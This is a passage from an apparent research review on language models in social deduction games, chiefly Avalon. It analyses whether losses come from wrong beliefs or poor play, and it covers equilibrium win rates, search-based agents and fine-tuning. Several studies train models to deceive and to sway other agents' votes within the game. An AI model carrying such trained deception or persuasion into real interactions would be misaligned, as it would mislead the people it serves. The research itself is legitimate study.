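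Even this comparison may exaggerate the role of beliefs. The model could only answer "increase", "decrease" or "same", and its verdicts didn't have to include exactly two evil players. It might have voted better with a fuller version of its own beliefs. The measured accuracy of beliefs is also a poor guide to win rates. With the middle-sized Llama, the F1 score for beliefs was 0.74 when they came from the model alone and 0.75 with full GRAIL, but the win rates were 18% and 72%. F1 doesn't measure whether the beliefs together identify a usable team.

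Rahimirad and colleagues don't report the opposite test, in which the model sees the graph's beliefs and casts its own votes. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in nine-player Werewolf in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. A separate program estimated everyone's roles, and the language model could see the main suspicions but still chose every action. The good side won 20.5% of 200 games without these estimates and 39% of 200 games when both sides could see their own estimates.

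Two other results don't fit the explanation that better beliefs produced this gain. The players' actions matched the program's top recommendation only about 21% of the time. The good side also won 31.3% of games when only the werewolves saw the estimates, compared with 25.3% when only the good side did. That gap could be chance, but if better inference explained the gain, the good side should have benefited most from its own estimates. Telling players more firmly to follow the program hardly changed how often they did so, and the good side won no more often.

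Training has also improved inference without improving play as much. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that reinforcement fine-tuning made models better at inferring players' sides from Avalon transcripts, but training on the outcomes of full games was unstable.

Gao and colleagues propose giving players scrambled estimates in the same format as the real ones. If the good side won as often with the scrambled estimates, the content of the beliefs could not explain the improvement. The same control would be useful in Avalon, with the model choosing its own votes.

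## Choosing teams and votes: optimal play and search

A player who knows who is evil can still propose the wrong team, or vote in a way that lets the Assassin identify Merlin. The good side's win rate under the best possible play is a useful baseline for judging how well models make these choices. Carminati and colleagues calculated this rate exactly for several small versions of Avalon.

### How often the good side could win

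The hidden-role equilibrium is a solution concept in which the good side commits to a joint strategy before anyone draws a card. The evil side then learns that strategy and picks the best reply to it. The value of the game is the highest chance of winning that the good side can guarantee against any opponent.

The order in which the two sides commit to a strategy matters. If the evil side had to commit first, the good players could agree on a long random password and all announce it in the first round. The evil players couldn't have planned for it, so they would expose themselves at once.

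Carminati and colleagues also assume that any two players can exchange private messages, which others can see being sent but can't read. Since most players are good, the players can use cryptography to imitate a trusted referee. Everyone privately tells the referee what they know, though evil players can lie, and the referee tells them which team to propose and how to vote.

In the five-player game without special roles, evil players let the two-person missions succeed, so the good side needs one success from the three missions that take three people. Only one of the ten possible three-person teams is all good, and careful evil players give no clue which one it is, so the good side wins 3 times in 10 if it tries a different team each time.

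Merlin can give the referee the names of the evil players. Both evil players can also claim to be Merlin and name the wrong people, so the referee may have three lists. It picks teams that fit one list until a mission fails, then tries the next. Each false list causes at most one failed mission, so the good side always completes three missions. The teams don't show who supplied the true list, so the Assassin has to guess which of the three good players is Merlin. The good side therefore wins two games in three. *Mechanically Solving Avalon* (Ben, 2017) points out that no strategy can guarantee more.

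The table gives values in percent. In every version with Merlin, an evil player makes a final guess.

| Special roles | Three missions completed, five players | Final guess correct, five players | Good side wins, five players | Good side wins, six players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | – | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Merlin | 100.0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Merlin, Mordred | 66.9 | 38.7 | 41.0 | 52.5 |
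| Merlin, two Mordreds | 50.0 | 44.4 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| Merlin, Percival, Mordred, Morgana | 90.5 | 38.3 | 55.8 | not computed |

With two Mordreds, Merlin can't see either evil player, but he still helps the good side. If only one player claims to be Merlin, the referee knows that player is good. That leaves six possible good teams instead of ten, so three tries find the right one half the time. But every team now includes Merlin. If the first team fails and a later one succeeds, the evil side can narrow him down to the two good players who were on both. Even with perfect play, the good side can't use what it learns from Merlin without revealing something about who he is.

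Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that people can't run these cryptographic protocols at a table, but they don't calculate values for games with only public talk. Good players could always ignore the private channel, so their values without it can't be higher than with it and are probably lower.

### Comparison with games that models and people played

The best comparison is the five-player game with Merlin and the Assassin.

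| Players | Conversation | Good side's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal play | Private messages | 66.7% |
| People on ProAvalon.com | Public chat | 40.3% |
| AvalonBench's scripted bots | None | 38.2% |
| DeepRole in every seat | None | 34.4% |
| GPT-3.5 in every seat | Public | 16.7% |

The figures for people and DeepRole come from Serrino and colleagues. They used a different rule for rejected teams than the other studies in the table, so small differences between their figures and the others mean little.

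DeepRole is a useful reference point because it plays well without language. It simulates continuations of the game many times and shifts towards the moves that would have most improved its results, using neural networks to estimate each side's chances later in the game. When it played with four people, its side won 60% of 80 games, compared with 48% for a person in the same position. The people could chat, but DeepRole neither wrote nor read messages. Even such a strong program wins only about a third of its games on the good side, which suggests that the game is hard to win without talking, though nobody has proved that its strategy is optimal.

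Some agents win more often than the equilibrium rate, which is possible when their opponents play badly. That rate is 33% for six players without special roles, but the graph-informed agent GRAIL won about two thirds of such games, both against language models and against people. Its opponents must have revealed themselves in ways that an ideal evil side would not. In the five-player games of *The Stackelberg Speaker*, good players using ReAct, ReCon or Strategist won between 70% and 78%. They would win at most 67% on average against an Assassin who guessed at random, so those Assassins probably did worse than random.

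### Strategist: written strategies tested by search

In *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes strategies and then improves them through simulated games. It writes a short Python function, called a value heuristic, that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. It also writes a worksheet of questions for a player to answer before speaking, such as whom they suspect and how they could raise doubts without a direct accusation.

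The improvement process for a value heuristic repeats these steps:

1. The program picks one of the better functions and finds positions where its estimate differs most from the result of looking ahead.
2. The language model reads a description of those positions and suggests improvements, which go into a queue.
3. The program chooses an idea from the queue, and the model rewrites a function to include it.
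4. The new function plays simulated games against others, and its win rate becomes its score.
5. The idea's own score rises or falls with the change in win rate, so a good idea can be reused on other functions.

To choose an idea, the program balances past success against the need to try new things:

priority = average improvement + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of trials, n is the number of trials of this idea, and c sets how much the program favours rarely tried ideas.

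In a real game, a language model first reads the discussion and updates the probability that each player is evil and that each is Merlin. It also predicts how the others will act next. The search then samples possible deals of the roles from those beliefs, tries each available action in each deal, and looks ahead assuming that everyone later follows the value heuristic. The action with the best average result becomes the player's intention. When the player must speak, the model writes a speech to support that intention. The search doesn't compare wordings because there are too many.

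Light and colleagues keep separate probabilities for each player, although they note that a full treatment would cover every combination of good and evil players. The failed mission example in the previous section showed that estimates about a team can be badly wrong when they are based on separate probabilities.

The printed functions are also crude. One gives the good side an 80% chance when the proposed team has no evil members and 20% otherwise. Before the final guess, it gives the good side a 10% chance if the Assassin is on the current team and 90% if he isn't, which has little to do with whether the Assassin has identified Merlin. The function doesn't depend on how Merlin has voted, so it doesn't directly reward him for hiding what he knows.

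The worksheets do take hiding into account. After a simulated speech by Merlin, the good players rate how much it raised or lowered their suspicion that he is evil, and the evil players rate how likely he is to be Merlin. The worksheet's score is the worse of the two results. This penalises Merlin for giving himself away or seeming evil, but it doesn't measure whether the speech leads to better teams. In one example, Merlin complains about "voting patterns" in the game's first discussion, before anyone has voted, because the worksheet included a question about them and the model invented an answer.

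### What Strategist's results support

Strategist won 52.5% of games against agents using ReAct, give or take 2.5 points, so the two may be equally good. It did better against an adapted version of ReCon, winning 61.1%, give or take 5.5 points. Strategist wrote about as much text per round as ReCon, so extra output can't explain that lead.

Light and colleagues also compared Strategist's value heuristics with neural networks trained in the style of DeepRole. Strategist won 44% of its Avalon games and the networks won 33%. Both methods learned from 160 simulated games. The original DeepRole used 45 networks, each trained on 120,000 positions, so this comparison tests learning from little data and doesn't show that Strategist plays better than DeepRole.

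Ten graduate students with experience of Avalon also played six-player games, with one student and five Strategist agents in each. Over 30 games, people won 36.7% of the time and Strategist 33.3%. Light and colleagues list higher win rates than human players among their contributions, but people won slightly more often in these games, and the difference is well within what chance could produce.

These 30 games were probably the ones without conversation, since each student played three silent games and one with dialogue, for totals of 30 and 10. The 33.3% win rate is strangely low. Two of the six players are evil, so a third of all players win even if the good side loses every game. Either the good side hardly ever won or the figure leaves out some of the agents. Its standard error is consistent with about 60 results, but five agents in 30 games would produce 150.

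The students rated the agents better than people at concealment but worse at reasoning and cooperation. An experimenter rated the students, so the two sets of scores came from different judges. The voting records give more direct evidence on concealment. Strategist's votes varied less with its role than people's did, and it voted less predictably as Merlin.

### AvalonPlay: a leader choosing uncertain teammates

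*Cooperation on the Fly* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents AvalonPlay, a benchmark that focuses on the leader's choice of a team. Seven language models play Merlin, Percival, two Servants, Morgana, a Minion and the Assassin. The five missions take two, three, three, four and four players. Evil players must play a fail on every mission they join, but each of the last two missions fails only if it receives at least two. Votes are secret, and the good side wins by completing three missions. The Assassin still guesses who Merlin is, but the guess doesn't count in the results, so Merlin loses nothing by revealing himself.

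Shi and colleagues report games won, missions won and team accuracy, which is how often a good leader picks a team whose mission succeeds. The table gives the results in percent, with GPT-4 playing every seat and 30 games per row.

| Method | Games won by good side | Missions won by good side | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 50.0 | 51.3 | 64.0 |
| Basic prompt, no discussion | 46.6 | 48.0 | 69.3 |
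| Chain of thought | 53.3 | 54.7 | 70.7 |
| ReAct | 50.0 | 52.6 | 63.4 |
| CodeAct | 63.3 | 59.3 | 83.0 |

Some of this accuracy requires no inference. A good leader who picks himself and fills the rest of the team at random would avoid evil players half the time on the first, fourth and fifth missions and a fifth of the time on the other two. Merlin can always avoid them. If Merlin led a quarter of the time and the other good leaders chose at random, team accuracy would be just over 50%.

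CodeAct is Shi and colleagues' own method. Ordinary players see their 15 most recent messages and selected key facts. A CodeAct leader also gets an organised record of its private knowledge and every earlier mission, then writes and runs a Python program to work out who is good. Team accuracy improves a lot, but CodeAct wins only three more games than chain of thought, 19 compared with 16. Shi and colleagues changed the leader's memory and its way of reasoning at the same time, so the results don't show which helped more.

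One printed program by GPT-4 shows that writing code doesn't guarantee sound logic. Players 2, 4 and 7 completed the second mission, so all three must be good. The first mission, with players 1 and 3, failed because exactly one of them was evil. The third mission, with players 1, 2 and 4, also failed, so player 1 is evil and player 3 is good. Players 2, 3, 4 and 7 are therefore good, and players 1, 5 and 6 must be evil. But the program stops after finding two evil players, labels player 6 good and ends up with five "good" players. It then chooses players 2, 3, 4 and 6 for the team.

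This team includes an evil player but would still succeed, because a single fail vote isn't enough to defeat the fifth mission. AvalonPlay would therefore count a choice based on a false belief as accurate.

The discussions contained more basic mistakes. Players relied on the latest round and forgot earlier ones. In one game, GPT-4 as player 5 said that player 6 hadn't been on a mission recently, although player 6 had just completed one. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often picked the wrong number of teammates, and their votes sometimes contradicted the reasoning they had just written. Shi and colleagues don't report how often these contradictions occurred. They found that letting the players talk didn't clearly improve their results, perhaps because false statements spread from one player to the next.

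### Merlin's vote on a bad team

In a full game of Avalon, Merlin can know exactly who is evil and still face a hard choice. Suppose five players are voting on a team with an evil member. Merlin knows this, and both evil players will vote for the team. The Servants are unsure, so each has a 50% chance of voting yes.

Merlin wants to stop the team, but his vote matters only if both Servants also vote no, which happens a quarter of the time. If both vote yes, the team goes ahead and he is the only player who objected. Everyone votes at once, so he has to choose without knowing how the Servants will vote.

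Suppose the good side has a 70% chance of completing three missions if it blocks this team and a 50% chance if it approves the team. Suppose also that the Assassin knows Merlin's voting habits, as in Carminati and colleagues' solution concept, and has no other evidence.

| Merlin's habit | Good side completes three missions | Assassin then finds Merlin | Good side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects a bad team | 55% | 56% | 24% |
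| Always approves it | 50% | 58% | 21% |
| Rejects it half the time, like a Servant | 52.5% | 33% | 35% |

If Merlin always rejects bad teams, the Assassin can look for him among the good players who voted no. Always approving them is no safer, because the Assassin can then look among those who voted yes. If Merlin votes the way a Servant would, his votes don't reveal his role, but half the time he has to approve a team he knows is bad. In this example, protecting his identity is worth more than the extra chance of blocking the team.

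Whether Merlin should reject a team that he knows includes an evil player depends on the score and the conversation. If two missions have already failed, another sabotaged mission ends the game and the Assassin doesn't need to find Merlin, so Merlin should reject the team. If Merlin can give the Servants a public reason to doubt the team before the vote, they are more likely to reject it too, so his own vote can help block the team and will stand out less.

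Serrino and colleagues describe videos of DeepRole's games with people that show both sides of this choice. In one, DeepRole played Merlin and kept rejecting clearly clean teams, apparently to look ignorant. This exasperated a human Servant, but the good side won. In another, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed clean teams. The missions succeeded, but DeepRole, playing the Assassin, identified him and won the game for the evil side.

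## Separating wrong beliefs from poor play

A Servant who votes for a team with an evil member may have believed everyone on the team was good, or may have suspected someone and voted yes anyway. Researchers can distinguish these cases by recording what the player believes just before the vote. They can also tell a model the roles and see whether it plays better, or train it either to infer roles or to choose actions and see whether the other skill improves. In Avalon, they can also compare players who must infer the sides with Merlin and the evil players, who know them from the start.

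### Comparing choices with beliefs

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, split the expected cost of a choice into two parts:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

The belief-action gap is how much worse an agent's choice is than the best one available, judged by the agent's own beliefs. The value of perfect information is how much more the agent could expect to gain by learning the true situation before choosing.

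In the earlier example, player 3 is a Servant, the mission of players 1 and 2 has returned one fail, and each evil player sabotages 80% of the time. Player 3 now leads and wants a clean team of three. The best teams, such as 1, 3 and 4, have a 23% chance of being clean, while 3, 4 and 5 has a 9% chance. If he knows this and still picks 3, 4 and 5, his belief-action gap is 14 percentage points. The other 77 points, from 23% to 100%, are the value of perfect information, which no Servant has.

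Both measures take the player's beliefs as given. If player 3 were wrongly certain that 1 and 2 were the evil pair, picking 3, 4 and 5 would fit his belief, and both measures would be zero. Detecting this error requires comparing his belief with what the evidence supports. The table shows how many percentage points he loses to wrong beliefs and how many to poor play.

| What player 3 believes | Team he picks | Missing evidence | Wrong belief | Poor choice |
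|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 are evil | 3, 4, 5 | 77 | 14 | 0 |
| The correct probabilities | 3, 4, 5 | 77 | 0 | 14 |
| Players 1 and 2 are evil | 1, 3, 4 | 77 | 14 | −14 |

The first two rows look identical in the game record. In the third, he wrongly believes a team is bad but picks it anyway, so his two mistakes produce a good team.

This calculation needs a reference player with the same evidence as the model. Deb and Krishnan (2026) point out in *STOCKTAKE* that if the reference has access to hidden facts, the comparison can't distinguish "did not know" from "knew but did not act". Comparing a Servant with Merlin would have this problem. AvalonBench's scripted Servant avoids it in games without talk. No such reference exists for games with talk, because nobody can calculate exactly how much a remark should change a player's suspicions.

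Deb and Krishnan's own test has models order stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks, with hidden problems such as a failing supplier. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84% to 88% of these problems, typically within a week. Their overall scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, where a fixed rule that ignores every warning sign scores 0 and the reference program scores 1. Two models scored below 0 despite identifying most of the problems. Unlike the models, the reference program knew the exact probabilities behind the simulation, but that can't explain the differences among the models.

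*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the knowing-doing gap. In its experiment, a model repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs. Before each choice, it calculated a score for every option, including a bonus for those it had rarely tried. Deb and Krishnan recount that in tasks like this, models gave a correct rationale for 87% of decisions but still favoured the greedy choice over the one they had just calculated to be best.

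Measuring the gap from inside a model is harder. Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves. The average belief-action gap was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned, even though its estimated beliefs became less certain. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on its beliefs rather than sharpen them. But the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of its moves in new cases before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four moves. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in estimating the model's preferences.

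Asking a player whom it suspects is simpler, but the timing matters. In the grid world, the model had typically settled on its preferred move about halfway through its reasoning. If the same happens in Avalon, a suspicion a player writes down at the end of its reasoning may be a justification for a vote it has already chosen.

### Telling a model what it would otherwise have to infer

The most direct test would be to tell a Servant every player's true role, change nothing else and measure how much better it played. No published Avalon experiment appears to do this. The test would work best in a version without the final guess at Merlin, because otherwise the informed Servant would also have to hide what it knew. If it played as badly as before, wrong beliefs couldn't be its main problem. Even a Servant that played well with this information might struggle in an ordinary game, where it would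 have to act on probabilities.

Several studies come close to separating wrong beliefs from poor play. Rahimirad and colleagues varied the source of an agent's beliefs but used a fixed rule to cast its votes, so the model itself never had to act on better beliefs. Saad and colleagues trained a model that names suspects but doesn't play, though researchers could give its output to a model that does.

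Gao and colleagues did let the model act, in Werewolf, but they gave it a program's estimates of the roles rather than the true roles. The estimates weren't very accurate. When only the good side received them, the program's main suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 38% for a random choice. The estimates may still have made players more careful. The witch, a good player who can poison someone, used her poison in 29 of 200 games without the estimates and in 11 of 200 with them. She killed seven werewolves in each set of games, but the number of good players she killed fell from 22 to four. This caution could help the good side even if players rarely act on the program's main suspicion.

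*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) supplied true information about what players knew rather than about their roles. Its test has a model choose a move that depends on who knows what. In one condition the prompt listed what each player knew, and in the other the model had to work this out from the same facts. Most models chose far better with the list, which suggests wrong beliefs had been making their choices worse. The weakest models didn't improve, so they had some other problem as well. Models that reasoned before answering typically wrote out such a list themselves.

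In other tests, models have the right beliefs but don't use them. *SimpleToM* (2024) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B were right more than 95% of the time about what a character in a story knew, but only 10% to 25% of the time when they had to judge the character's behaviour in light of that knowledge. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) calls the first ability explicit theory of mind and the second applied theory of mind.

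In Avalon, a failure of applied theory of mind could still produce a wrong belief. A model playing Percival may know that Merlin can see the evil players but misidentify Merlin because it doesn't use this knowledge to interpret a candidate's votes.

### What informed players get wrong

Merlin and the evil players know which side everyone is on, so a failure to infer the sides can't explain their bad choices. When GPT-3.5 played AvalonBench's Assassin without discussion, its side won 26.7% of games, compared with 61.8% for Light and colleagues' scripted Assassin, a gap far too large to be chance. During the missions, the script uses only its knowledge of the sides. GPT-3.5 had the same knowledge and could have played the same way, but it won less than half as many games by failing missions.

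Hong and colleagues' planning method improved GPT-4's results as Merlin, which also fits this argument. But the method gave GPT-4 estimates of how other players would react, so some of the improvement may have come from better beliefs about those reactions.

Informed players also struggle in other games. In Mini-Mafia, the game in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), a detective learns who the mafioso is and has to convince the one other player still in the game. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini won 95 of 100 games when Grok 3 Mini played the other roles, but only 59 when Mistral 7B did. The detective would win about half the time if the undecided player chose at random between the detective and the mafioso. In one printed game, the detective revealed his finding late, and another player objected that a real detective "would reveal it decisively, not as a last resort". The players arrested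 the detective, and the mafioso won.

Knowledge can even leave players worse off. In the Chameleon game, everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows a secret word. The others try to identify the chameleon without helping him guess the word. If they said nothing informative, they would pick him out by chance one time in four, and he would then miss the word 15 times in 16. They would therefore win 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23%, of games. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found that language models won less often than that because their clues gave the word away.

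The argument from informed players has limits, because a model can lose track of its instructions and hold wrong beliefs even if it was told who is on which side. In AvalonBench, for example, an Assassin named a Servant as his evil partner. Asking the model to name the evil players just before each move would catch such mistakes.

The argument doesn't apply to the Assassin's final guess, because he still has to infer which good player is Merlin. But a lack of evidence can't fully explain why GPT-3.5 guessed so badly without discussion, because guessing at random would have been far more accurate. The model may have followed a misleading clue, or sometimes named a player it should have known was evil. Light and colleagues don't report whom it named.

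Hiding a role also depends on second-order beliefs. A Minion who sabotages the first mission may not realise how suspicious he will look, or he may think the failed mission is worth the suspicion. Ellawela's evil players let early missions succeed more often at higher reasoning effort, even though they had the same knowledge of who was on which side. They may have planned better or been better at predicting whom the others would suspect.

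In some situations, one choice is best whatever the other players believe. Suppose two missions have failed and an evil player is on the next team, where a single fail is enough to sink the mission. Playing a fail wins the game at once, and a pass can only give the good side another chance. A model that plays a pass here has played badly, unless it has misread the score or forgotten which side it is on. Researchers could count such mistakes to measure poor play without knowing a model's second-order beliefs.

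### Training on wins, inferences or votes

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and varied what the training rewarded. The model makes several attempts at the same situation, and a program scores each one. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely:

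advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

In the first experiment, each attempt was a whole game, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The trained model took different roles, and fixed, untrained models played the other roles. Its average score in Avalon was about 0.23 at the start and 0.39 at the end, but only about 0.25 over the whole run, so any improvement was late or unstable.

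A game's result is a poor guide to which decisions were good. A Servant who identifies both evil players and votes correctly still scores 0 if the others approve a bad team. Win-based ratings can also fail to measure a skill at all, as they did with deception in Mirakhor's Among Us games, where all 21 models scored below zero for deceiving others.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded each skill directly. For role inference, a model read part of a game and named each player's side. For influence, the model saw a proposed team and made one statement. The other players voted once before hearing the statement and again after, and the reward depended on whether the second vote went the intended way. The last column gives the increase in how often the vote went the intended way, apparently in percentage points.

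| Model | Sides named correctly, early in training | Sides named correctly, late in training | Gain in votes going the intended way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 10.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | unfinished | unfinished | 16.3 |

The gains in role inference are less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Calling every player good would score 0.60 in a five-player game and 0.67 in a six-player one, and only Qwen2.5-7B ended well above that level. Its scores for each mission are better evidence that it learned to use the record. Before training, its accuracy fell from 0.58 on the first mission to 0.41 on the third. After training, it scored 0.71 on the first, 0.85 on the second and 0.80 on the third.

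The paper describes its DeepSeek curve for Avalon role inference as a placeholder until a stable run finishes. In earlier runs, changes to the reward made the model better at finding evil players but worse at recognising good ones, or the reverse. The paper also lists Llama 3.1 8B among its models, but its results are for DeepSeek-7B.

These experiments show that small models can learn each skill when the reward is specific enough, but not which skill had been holding the models back, because Zhang and colleagues scored each model on the task it had trained for. If a model trained only to infer roles then voted better and won more often, that would be good evidence that wrong beliefs had been the problem.

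One experiment comes close to isolating play. It used One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf in which a player called the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes the vote. Zhang and colleagues rewarded models playing the Minion for steering votes towards a player of their choice and away from the werewolf. The werewolf team's win rate rose by 48 points with DeepSeek-7B and 16.5 with Qwen2.5-7B, but by only four to six points with the other three models. The Minion already knew whom to protect, so better role inference can't explain the gains. The models may have learned to argue better, or to judge whom the others were already willing to suspect.

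When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model only for winning at Avalon and kept it in the same role throughout training, only the Assassin improved steadily, while results for Merlin, the Servant and the Minion were noisy. They attribute this to the final guess, where the Assassin can win with one correct inference, which makes a win a much clearer signal for that role than for the others. The trained Assassin also began to give short, agreeable replies during the missions.

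That explanation is plausible, but the published curves show only the Assassin's wins and reply length, not how often the Assassin named Merlin correctly. Saying less could also have helped the Assassin get onto teams and fail missions. And since the other players never changed, the Assassin may have learned to recognize a habit of one model's Merlin, which wouldn't help against anyone else.

### Combining the two skills

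Zhang and colleagues also tested the skills together, first with prompts alone. In Werewolf, they asked players on the good side to write down their beliefs about roles, to plan how to influence the others, or to do both. The table shows the percentage of games the good side won.

| Model | Neither | Beliefs only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15 | 16 | 17 | 23 |
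| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 30 | 12 | 34 |
| GLM-4-9B | 19 | 21 | 21.5 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14 | 18 | 16 | 19 |

Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. The most interesting row is Qwen3-4B's, where planning how to influence other players lowered the win rate on its own but raised it slightly when the players also wrote down their beliefs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a persuasive player with the wrong suspicions misleads the group. If so, the effect of better play depends on the player's beliefs, and a model's losses can't always be divided between wrong beliefs and poor play.

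For full games, they trained every player on one side together and combined the rewards:

reward = inference + influence + useful events − invalid answers − leaks

Each term has its own weight. Useful events include choosing a favourable team. Leaks are illegal disclosures of private information. Although winning itself brought no reward, the trained side's win rate in Avalon rose from near zero to between 65% and 75%. Its inference score reached 0.85 to 0.90, and its influence score came close to 1.

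This result is much better than the one from training on wins, but both skills improved together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Because the win rate started near zero, some of the early gain could also have come from learning to give valid answers. The high influence score is hard to interpret too, because the players on the trained side were copies of one model and may have learned to follow each other without becoming more persuasive to anyone else. Training one side on inference alone and another on influence alone, then comparing their wins, would separate these explanations better.

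*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier study of Among Us, had more success with winning as the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning made a 1.5-billion-parameter model significantly better than an untrained 7-billion-parameter one. The full method, which includes an explicit reward for speaking, doubled the win rate of ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewards for particular skills may therefore be most useful in games like Avalon, where it is hard to tell from a win what a player did right.

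Zhang and colleagues also had evaluators rate complete Werewolf games, with the players' private beliefs visible. On a scale from 1 to 5, training raised the average rating for reading other players from 1.35 to 2.25 and for strategy from 1.21 to 2.38, but both were still low. The paper describes the evaluators as human, but one of its checks treats the language model Qwen3.7-Plus as an evaluator, so a model may have given many of the ratings.

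The trained side played against fixed opponents in the Avalon training, so it may have learned their weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tested for this only in nine-player Werewolf, where their trained good side won between 72% and 96% of games against nine different models. Its F1 score for identifying roles in those games was only 0.52 to 0.64. The good side starts with six players against three werewolves, so it can win by voting together even when some of its members' suspicions are wrong.
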